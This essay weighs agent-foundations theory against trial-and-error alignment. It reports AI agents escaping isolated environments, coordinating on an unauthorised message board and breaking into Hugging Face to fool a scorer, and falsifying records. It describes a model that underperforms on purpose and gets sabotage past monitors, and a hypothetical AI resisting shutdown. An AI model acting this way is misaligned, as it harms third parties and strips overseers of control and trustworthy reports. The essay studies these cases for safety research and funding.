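Wentworth is sure that ordinary training methods can't produce a corrigible AI, meaning one that lets people correct it and shut it down. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to him, agrees that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence this way would be reckless and would probably fail, but questions whether anyone can know in advance that it will fail.

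The author imagines an AI of roughly human ability running as thousands of copies. It reasons in readable language and is already fairly corrigible in situations that resemble its training. Interpretability specialists study its internals, other staff test whether it misbehaves when tempted, and it answers to one wise and cautious person. The author asks whether this project could improve the AI step by step until it was fully corrigible.

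The author groups Wentworth's worries into three dangers and guesses how likely each is to ruin the project: 25% for a jump in capability, 50% for deception and hidden problems, and 70% for confusion about what corrigibility is and how to measure it. If the three are independent, the chance of success is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. The author offers these figures tentatively, and they apply to a project run far more carefully than any real company is likely to run one.

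Theory may also have a role that the division into two kinds of world leaves out. Suppose that theorists clarified corrigibility enough to cut the 70% risk to 40%. The chance of success would rise to 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 22.5%. Theory would then be valuable because it made iteration more likely to work. But if the danger from deception were 90%, the same advance would raise the chance of success only from about 2% to 4.5%. Under these assumptions, theory and empirical work each make the other more valuable.

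Wentworth objected that training on behaviour that people label corrigible puts no direct pressure on how a system reasons internally. An AI might score well by describing a search of its own mind for bad intentions without having carried one out. The author compared this to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see whether a student understands, but each harder test the student passes is some evidence that they do, especially if the teacher has checked for cheating.

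Wentworth was not persuaded. He replied that when people can't observe something and measure a stand-in instead, they usually misunderstand how the two are related, so badly that the result is about as likely to move their beliefs in the wrong direction as in the right one. In his view, fields make progress when they can avoid this problem, for example because enough customers can recognise a bad product, while other fields mostly stagnate or pretend to make progress.

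Wentworth's argument is too strong as a general rule, since algebra tests do tell teachers something. It is more convincing when applied to the motives of a system that may know when people are watching. But it also counts against theory. Agent foundations is at risk of faking progress by Wentworth's standard, because theorists seldom have anything like a customer who can tell them that a definition is wrong.

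### What the July 2026 incident showed

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents, which the company meant to isolate, found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. The AI safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

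The order of events should worry anyone who relies on trial and error. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. They blocked one route and rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board. Within days, agents had set up another. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

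Training may have made matters worse. OpenAI later found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training had reinforced it. This resembles the executive's dashboard, because training rewarded success that the models had achieved in unintended ways. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

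Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the actions shown in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to trick the scorer rather than human investigators. But developers who iterate depend on such records to learn what went wrong.

However, much of the misbehaviour was easy to spot. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It now requires them whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools, and it is training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. The harm was also small enough for the company to learn from it, as optimists about gradual progress would predict.

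OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring switched on. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. No independent validation of the replay has appeared, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. The replay is also a weak test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

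A real incident in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI meant to isolate. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is a big improvement on July, although it was again a failure the company had learned to look for. At least one model still escaped two months after the break-in, so the evidence that OpenAI improved detection is stronger than the evidence that it fixed the behaviour.

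OpenAI has a modest safeguard against unfamiliar failures. Its first layer of monitoring uses simple classifiers to look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. Diario TI reports that the company also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity for closer review, because it is still studying whether the classifiers can detect unknown kinds of misalignment. Random sampling is a sensible way to find frequent problems that nobody anticipated, if the reviewer recognises them, but it will usually miss rare ones.

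This record also includes only failures that somebody found. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. California has sued the company, and its attorney general says the July incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A long list could mean that detection works well or that failures are common, and neither list shows how many failures went unnoticed.

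No one outside OpenAI has confirmed that the corrections work. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, but OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and their review did not cover the company's planned fixes. Better evidence may come from the agreements OpenAI announced in November with four outside evaluators. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

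### GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's corrections rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors.

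These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do rather than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no sign that the model hides coded reasoning in ordinary text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

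The two findings are hard to combine because flags count only the misbehaviour that a monitor catches. Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 90%, which gives 90 flags. If Astra gets 45 flags, it may have misbehaved 50 times if the monitor is equally good, or 100 times if the monitor catches only 45%. Such a large drop in detection would be surprising, since monitors can also examine a model's actions, but a smaller drop could still account for part of the improvement. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) opens by stating that the company can't claim progress in alignment unless it can measure it. If monitoring gets worse as models change, it becomes harder to compare one model with the next.

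Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) base this conclusion on two indirect measures, both of which they call imperfect. The first is how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and the second is how well it can control what it writes. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved the first, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. Even gradual progress could therefore erode one of the main tools that developers use to see failures.

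OpenAI found the problem with Astra before release and published it, which is how iteration should begin. But it released the model with additional monitoring and without correcting the problem. It wrote that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

Companies have some choice here. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable. If such a standard worked, it would be one way to raise q, and it would compete with theory for a funder's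 money.

### Would theory have helped?

Theory probably would not have done much to prevent the July incident. OpenAI had known about reward hacking, the tendency of AI systems to earn rewards in unintended ways, for about a decade. It lacked monitoring on the relevant tests, stronger isolation, and a way for the team that saw the problem to warn the people who could stop it. OpenAI could have switched on its ordinary production safeguards without a new theory of agency, and it found in a later evaluation that they could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

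Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objected that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic when it isn't. He may be right about future systems. Even if he is, it doesn't follow that agent foundations research would solve the problem.

Theorists had studied when an agent should cooperate with copies of itself, a question that bears on the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that agents working on the same task cooperated with their copies, and that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Somebody familiar with the theory might have thought to check for this before running thousands of agents side by side. But that is easy to say in hindsight, and the check itself would have been an experiment. OpenAI attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents had learned to work together, and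 an empirical researcher could also have suspected that cause. At most, the incident supports having a few theorists who talk regularly to the people designing tests.

Astra's reasoning is a better case for theory. If developers can no longer trust what a model writes, they have to infer its aims from its internals and behaviour, and clearer concepts of goals and deception might help. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. Aircraft engineers can extend their test results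 to untested conditions because they have well-established physics. A good theory of agency might let AI developers do the same, but current agent foundations research is far from providing one.

The events of 2026 therefore support the claim that trial and error has serious gaps more strongly than the claim that theory can fill them. In the logarithmic share model, a funder whose confidence in trial and error fell from 80% to 60% would more than double theory's share. But if the same funder also decided that theory was a tenth as productive, rather than a quarter, theory's share would return to about 6% (0.04/0.64).

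## The case from a later jump or a new architecture

Even if a funder concludes from the record of 2026 that trial and error is working well enough, it could stop working later. Capability might rise gradually for years and then jump, or companies might switch to systems that work differently from today's language models. Either could happen without the other, since a language model could suddenly become far more capable, and a new design could arrive slowly, starting out worse than the models it eventually replaces.

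### How gradual progress could turn into a jump

If AI systems do more of the work of improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for making advanced AI safe, and they borrow a growth model from economics to show when this feedback would run away. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the research effort that goes into improving it. In the model, efficiency grows at the rate

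(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ.

θ is a constant, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves, and λ measures how much extra effort speeds up discovery. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, effort is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With λ = 1 and β = 0.8, each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months.

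Nobody knows whether λ or β is larger. In computer chess, which has the best data, the estimate of λ/β is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so 1 is just over one standard error away. In four other areas of software, the median estimates are above 1, but the differences are not statistically significant. The model overestimates growth by leaving out the computing power that experiments need, and underestimates it by assuming that nobody builds more computers. The speed-up that METR's staff estimated at Anthropic could be an early sign of this feedback.

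Even runaway AI research would produce many intermediate systems for researchers to study, but they might have only weeks to study each one.

A sharp left turn is a different kind of jump, defined in the Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* as one in which an AI's capabilities generalise across many domains but the alignment it showed earlier does not. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that this will happen by default. He imagines a company that trains an AI in games and simulations to follow instructions, to let operators remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI learns to reason effectively about things far outside its training and starts resisting shutdown, because being shut down would interfere with whatever it is trying to achieve.

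He argues that poor reasoning leads to failure in almost any environment, so many kinds of training push a system towards the same sound ways of thinking. Nothing pushes it equally hard towards the goals its makers intended. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but once humans could think abstractly, they invented condoms. An AI wouldn't need to redesign itself to make a similar leap in ability, since humans outstripped other animals without rewriting their own brains.

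Critics of the comparison with evolution include Quintin Pope, who argued in 2023 that humans pulled ahead because they could pass knowledge to one another far faster than other animals can. Language models already absorb human knowledge in bulk, so he doesn't expect them to make a similar leap. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, replied that people also make progress by working out which ideas make sense and continuing to build on those, and that an AI that could do all of this by itself might go far beyond what people know.

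Shah and colleagues think that large jumps in general ability are unlikely as long as computing power, data and research effort grow steadily. When thousands of researchers work on different parts of a problem, a breakthrough in one part usually leaves the others as bottlenecks. They also searched for individual tasks on which a model went straight from guessing to over 90% accuracy, and found only a few. In the two cases they describe, the computing power used in training had risen about tenfold or more.

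Some apparent jumps come from how people score tests. Suppose a test gives credit for a ten-step problem only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves 11% of such problems, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves 90%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore produces a jump in the score. But Shah and colleagues concede that the score may be what people care about. For example, a hacker needs every step of an attack to work.

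This evidence is mostly about capability, while Soares is mainly worried about alignment. An AI's test scores could rise smoothly even as it works out that its goals conflict with its makers'. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its weaker predecessor, which is the opposite of what one would expect during a sharp left turn. However, Soares predicted that measures of alignment would improve before the turn and create a false sense of security. He admitted that this is an inconvenient feature of his view, because doubters may stay unconvinced until it is too late.

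Surveys of AI researchers don't settle the matter. In a 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. By then it would be too late to start funding theory. The survey also predates most of the progress that makes the question urgent.

### If future systems are unlike today's

A new architecture could limit how much researchers can learn about future AI from current systems. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) arranges safety research groups by how similar they assume future AI will be to present systems. If general AI uses algorithms like today's, it will probably have more severe versions of some of the same safety problems, and solutions should carry over to some degree. This favours experiments on current systems. Researchers who don't assume similarity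 have more reason to derive safety properties from first principles, or to look for other designs that would be safe.

Krakovna noted that researchers in industry tended to assume more similarity between current and future AI systems than those at MIRI did. She considered MIRI's controversial research quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. On her portfolio view, a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

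This is a good way to find gaps, but it doesn't show that a particular project fills one. A group can assume that future AI will be unfamiliar and still have no method that would work on it. Theory also isn't the only way to cover neglected assumptions. Krakovna also wanted more work on systems moderately similar to current AI, on less popular learning algorithms, and on AI built from many modules. MIRI's research focused on a unified agent, so it did not cover the modular case.

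Eight years later she co-wrote DeepMind's plan, which relies heavily on future systems being similar to current ones. Shah and colleagues assume that companies will keep building frontier AI within the current paradigm for the foreseeable future. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general ability won't jump while the inputs grow steadily, although it may rise very quickly in calendar time. If progress is continuous, they can test their methods on each generation of models and plan only for abilities they can foresee. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. They write that other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees but may not be ready in time.

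They say openly what would follow if they were wrong. If the current paradigm stalls, much of their research will lose its relevance, but the danger will also shrink. If a new paradigm replaces it, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to fundamentally rethink their approach. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

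The likelihood of a paradigm change depends on how broadly the current paradigm is defined. Shah and colleagues define it broadly, as systems based on large-scale learning and search, with growing amounts of computing power and data and better algorithms. Their examples of a break from it are emulations of human brains and systems that do very little learning. An AI could therefore be very different from a language model and still belong to the current paradigm.

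Smaller changes can matter too. Shah and colleagues noted that standard architectures limit how much sequential reasoning a model can do, and suggested that very powerful reasoning might require significant architectural innovation. Astra's looped Transformers are a change in that direction, though it isn't clear how much they contributed to making its reasoning harder to monitor. Astra still belongs to the current paradigm, so developers can lose a safety tool without a paradigm change.

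The case that the current paradigm will last is strongest for the next few years. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and the amount needed to reach a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about 11 each year. Shah and colleagues cite a study that found that a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030. A rival paradigm would also have to compete with huge investments in chips and trained staff. But Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising costs give companies a stronger incentive to look for a cheaper approach.

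Byrnes is less sure that language models have everything they need. Mathematicians built up their subject over centuries without proof-checking software because they could judge which ideas made sense. In early 2025, he thought that publicly available models could not make much open-ended progress of this kind. A person who notices a mistaken belief can correct it for good, while a model in use could keep the correction only within its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. He allowed that models might overcome this within a year. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on short research tasks during 2026, so his assessment of what models can do is probably out of date, even if models still keep little of what they learn after training.

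If companies build models that keep learning after release, pre-release tests will become less informative because the models will change. Shah and colleagues call one version of this risk goal drift and leave it for future work. An AI might acquire new concepts that no longer match the ones used to define its goals, and its goals might change as a result. Theorists have studied this problem, which they call an ontological crisis, since at least 2011. It is a risk that a major developer has postponed and that theorists could work on now.

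### Does theory carry over to unknown systems?

The claim that theory covers unfamiliar AI rests on the idea that agency doesn't depend on what an agent is made of. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares agency to computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove results that applied to any computer, whatever its parts. They also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. If agency is similar, theorists can start now and their results will apply to whatever companies build next.

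But computation may be unusually easy to define. A critic who replied to Altair pointed out that people also have intuitive ideas that nobody has managed to formalise neatly, and agency could be one of them. In the same discussion, two other readers corrected his claim that Alan Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Turing's 1936 paper tried to solve a problem in pure mathematics. This makes it a more impressive example of theory applying to machines that didn't exist yet, but it is less encouraging for a funder, who has to pick out useful theory in advance.

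The field has already been through one moderate change of architecture. When Krakovna wrote in 2017, safety researchers were most interested in reinforcement learning agents, many of which played games. Their main interest has since shifted to language models, and some of the earlier empirical work carried over well. She cites an experiment in which people used feedback to teach an AI to do a backflip, and developers now train language models with methods that grew out of that one. She also expected future agents to exploit their reward functions in cleverer ways, and in July 2026 the agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to fool an automated scorer.

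Theory has had a smaller success. In a comment on Altair's post, Cole Wyeth said he had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without special training, on a prediction task based on Solomonoff's theory, and that they apparently did. If so, a theory from 1964 describes something about systems that nobody had in mind then. Wyeth called the evidence very loose, and knowing that a model predicts well doesn't make it safe.

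This comparison may understate the value of theory. Both kinds of system are neural networks that learn by similar methods, and existing empirical research would carry over less well after a more radical change. For example, human feedback would be little use for training a system that hardly learned at all. Still, the one change that has happened gives no evidence that theory carries over better than experimental work.

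### The dispute over realism about rationality

An idealised model may also be so general that it describes no real system well. AIXI, for example, is a theoretical agent that predicts using Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it. Rice and Manheim report Dewey's objection that AIXI is very close to HRAD but doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI. Real systems have limited time and memory, and the idealised model may leave out the shortcuts that make them work.

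Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, attributed his doubts about agent foundations to his disagreement with a mindset he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* dates the phrase to September 2018 and notes that people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo explained that realists expect rationality to be like momentum, which is mass times velocity and which physicists can prove things about. He thought it was probably more like evolutionary fitness, because reasoning in both humans and neural networks is messy. Fitness is as central to biology as momentum is to physics, but biologists can't write a simple equation for it because it depends on an organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. Ngo later described the core disagreement as one about how much people can learn from the ideal of unlimited intelligence about the AI systems they are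 worried about.

One reader answered Ngo with an example from astronomy. People who insisted that planets move in circles were wrong, but their successors found the true laws, while people who thought planets too complicated for mathematics had no way to make progress. Ngo accepted the example but doubted that it applied to sociologists studying happiness or investors asking why start-ups succeed. He thought people in such fields can make progress by experiment, while theorists might spend a long time on elegant equations that rest on unjustified simplifications.

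Some theorists reject realism as well. Rice and Manheim quote Demski, who wrote in 2018 that he didn't think there was a true rationality or a true decision theory out in the world. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused about agency, and AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were that confused. Ngo, who criticised realism in a 2018 essay, said in a 2025 comment on Altair's post that he now held something very close to that view, and that people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. His change of mind isn't strong evidence that rationality has a precise theory, but funders shouldn't cite the 2018 essay as his current opinion.

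How precise a theory needs to be depends on how much people need to build on it. Rice and Manheim call a theory precise if it holds up across at least two levels of abstraction, and imprecise if it holds up across one at most. A precise theory in economics would lead from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions. In AI safety, researchers might have to get from a definition of agency to a design principle, from the principle to a working system, and from the system to its behaviour in the world. If a conclusion has a 90% chance of holding at each of these three steps, it has a 73% chance of holding through all three. At 60% per step, the chance is 22%. Rohin Shah, the lead author of DeepMind's plan, has long doubted that MIRI's theories could support two or more levels.

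Defenders reply that concepts such as fitness can be useful without exact equations. Anyone who understands natural selection will expect bacteria to evolve resistance to an antibiotic, even though nobody can calculate a bacterium's fitness from its genes. Yudkowsky, whom Rice and Manheim also quote, expected something similar of agent foundations. He wrote in 2016 that techniques fit for use in a real AI would probably have very simple cores, and that the complicated parts of the theory wouldn't carry over.

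This is a convincing defence of some theory, but it also shows that loose concepts can't replace testing. A doctor who expects resistance can send a sample to a laboratory to find out which drugs still work. Researchers with a rough concept of agency would likewise know what to look for in an unfamiliar AI, but they would need time to examine it, and it would have to be fairly harmless.

### Why one programme may not cover both

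Loose concepts are therefore a better preparation for a new architecture than for a jump. If a new kind of AI arrives gradually, researchers can still use trial and error. They lose some of their tools and have to relearn a lot, but they can learn on weak systems. General concepts could speed up this learning, while a theory that applied only to language models might be useless. Theorists could also keep refining the concepts as the new systems appeared.

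Preparing for a sharp left turn in language models would require a theory of how their goals change as their reasoning improves. The theory could draw on what researchers know about how companies build and train these models, and researchers could check parts of it on current ones. It wouldn't need to cover brain emulations, but it would have to be fairly precise and ready in advance, because people might have no chance to correct it afterwards. Altair's kind of research doesn't look well suited to this. He sees no use in experiments on current models for his own work, because he thinks those models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand.

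Theory could also help a funder judge how likely a jump is. Soares wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his belief in a sharp left turn. A theory that settled that question might be worth funding even if developers could not use it to build anything.

| What happens | What researchers would still have | What they would need from theory |
|---|---|---|
| AI-driven research greatly speeds up progress | Many intermediate systems, but little time | Results that developers can apply within weeks |
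| Language models take a sharp left turn | A familiar architecture, but misleading test results | A precise account of how such models' goals change |
| A new architecture arrives gradually | Time, and weak systems to study | General concepts that apply to many architectures |
| A new architecture brings a jump | Very little | A precise theory that applies to almost any agent |

The combination in the last row would be the hardest to prepare for, and it is a real possibility. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that past smooth progress may be a poor guide after a large enough paradigm change. Only something like the universal theory Wentworth hopes for would be an adequate hedge against this combination, but critics consider that kind of theory the least likely to exist.

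These differences affect how much a programme should get. The logarithmic share model gave theory 59 people in a field of a thousand, assuming theory could help in all of the 20% of cases where trial and error fails. Suppose instead that 10 of those 20 percentage points come from hidden failures, 6 from a jump in language models, and 4 from a new architecture that changes too fast for trial and error. A programme that could help only with the new architecture would get 0.01/0.81 of the field, or about 12 people. One that could also help with the jump would get about 30. Anyone who asks for funding for 30 people should be able to explain how a theory general enough for an unknown architecture will also be specific enough to predict what happens inside a language model.

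## Whether the theory would be used when it was needed

A theory that correctly described a sudden jump in capability would help only if AI companies used it. In 2024 Ryan Kidd, who makes grants in AI safety, published a post about his funding, and a commenter called James was sceptical of the option-value argument, which holds that such research would become valuable if alignment turned out harder than expected. James doubted that anyone would use the research even then.

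James argued that a slow takeoff makes alignment much easier, so all the prominent approaches rely heavily on takeoff being slow. Nobody knows how fast it will be, and he thought people had mostly given up trying to find out. Even if agent foundations produced good results, he argued, developers would keep using methods that assume a slow takeoff, because those are many times easier. He thought this would probably be fine if takeoff is slow, but that if it is fast, everyone would die and the theory would go unused.

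This objection also applies to theory funded as a hedge. Finished results do no more good than unfinished ones if companies ignore them.

James allowed two exceptions. Researchers might find ways to notice a fast takeoff before it does any damage, with evidence convincing enough to cause a pause or make leading companies drop plans that depend on a slow takeoff. Or theorists might find a method that beats the current ones even in a slow takeoff, and companies would switch to it without needing a warning. He thought both were pretty unlikely but said that didn't make working on them a mistake.

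How unlikely companies are to adopt the better method depends on the kind of theory it comes from. Using a theory for agents built from scratch would require companies to abandon the neural networks they have spent years and many billions of dollars on. A theory that predicted how existing networks behave could become one more test before release.

### Three conditions for exercising the option

Exercising the option means expanding theory research and applying its results once evidence shows that they are needed. That requires a recognisable warning in time (W), research that expands fast enough to produce something usable (E), and developers who adopt the result although it costs them capability or delay (A). The probability of all three is

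P(use) = P(W) × P(E | W) × P(A | W and E).

If each of the three steps has a 50% chance, given the steps before it, the option has a 12.5% chance of being used. If adoption has only a 10% chance, that falls to 2.5%. Doubling any step's probability doubles the chance that the option is used, so a grant that makes warnings clearer or adoption more likely can add as much to the option's value as a grant to theorists.

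Multiplying the average probabilities of each step can also make the option look worse than it is, because the steps tend to succeed together. A warning that frightens funders into expanding research will probably frighten developers too. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an unmistakable warning, after which research expands in time with probability 60% and developers adopt the result with probability 80%. Suppose there is also a 30% chance of an ambiguous warning, after which those probabilities are 20% and 10%. The chance of use is then 4.8% + 0.6%, or 5.4%. A funder who multiplied the 40% chance of either warning by the weighted average probabilities of expansion (30%) and adoption (27.5%) would get only 3.3%. Most of the option's value in this example comes from unmistakable warnings, so a funder shouldn't count every worrying incident as a chance to use the theory.

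### How developers responded to warnings in 2026

James expected developers to press on. In 2026 two of the leading ones stopped some of their work several times.

OpenAI paused access to a model it had trained for long-running tasks and was testing internally. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI used those failures to build new evaluations.

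The break-in at Hugging Face led to a bigger interruption. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

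Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had stopped any part of development over safety. The company's policy had committed it to pausing at the Critical threshold. This is mildly encouraging for adoption of the theory, since a company that commits to an action in writing beforehand has less room to argue itself out of it. But the threshold was for hacking ability, and no comparable rule specifies when a company should stop relying on trial and error.

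Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, which it disclosed on July 30. A month later, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again after the September escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error. This pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, until October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of AI agents attack its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolation and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed. Three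 weeks later, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several more vulnerabilities, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

On September 28 OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers raised safety concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The delay has lasted longer than the training pauses. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still cited the model as an example of one the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

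On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay, which did not follow an incident. The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

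Some outsiders doubted that Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining was a real sacrifice. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an insider would expose a fake pause. Anthropic acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026).

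### Were these the right warnings?

Developers can evidently recognise a warning when a model breaks into another company, but they are worse at recognising earlier signs. OpenAI conceded in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Most of the warnings also pointed to particular faults, such as a badly configured service or a test that nobody was monitoring. The natural response to a fault is to fix it, which is more trial and error. A company would turn to theory only if it concluded that fixing faults was no longer enough, and nothing in 2026 led OpenAI or Anthropic to conclude that. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice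 that it could not, or why it would then stop.

One warning did concern the speed of takeoff. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the Hugging Face incident, and the other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. James had thought evidence of a fast takeoff was unlikely to persuade anyone to pause, which now looks too pessimistic.

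James's conclusion about theory has held up better. Amodei wants to slow capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He is trying to keep takeoff slow enough for existing methods, and neither company has replaced those methods with ones that would survive a fast takeoff. Theory becomes less necessary if the slowdown works, but if it fails, companies will still be relying on the same methods, as James predicted.

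### Where the time went

OpenAI used its August pause to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also began applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, for instance by improving the reward models that score behaviour and by training models to be more honest about what they have done. In September it used the time for security tests and repairs.

Besides delaying a model, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others will follow, including some who lead capabilities work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Some of the staff who moved to alignment could in principle work on theory, but neither company has announced plans to expand agent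 foundations.

Amodei's case for slowing down suggests that the extra time would go to experiments rather than theory. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He supports slowing down now because researchers can learn so much from current models. The original argument for agent foundations was nearly the opposite, that theorists could start before there were suitable systems to experiment on.

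It also fits outsiders' descriptions of Anthropic. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* summarises the company's strategy as repeatedly improving empirical oversight methods, with help from interpretability, and building AI of roughly human ability that can assist with alignment.

These companies are most likely to use theory in safety cases, which OpenAI had introduced as a process by mid-November. Staff may use a theory of agency if it helps them argue that a system is safe, but they may be satisfied with test results.

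### What developers will pay

Developers have accepted some large expenses and delays for safety. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models, and it says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delay. A theory that could be used alongside existing models, with similar expense and delay, would have a reasonable chance of adoption.

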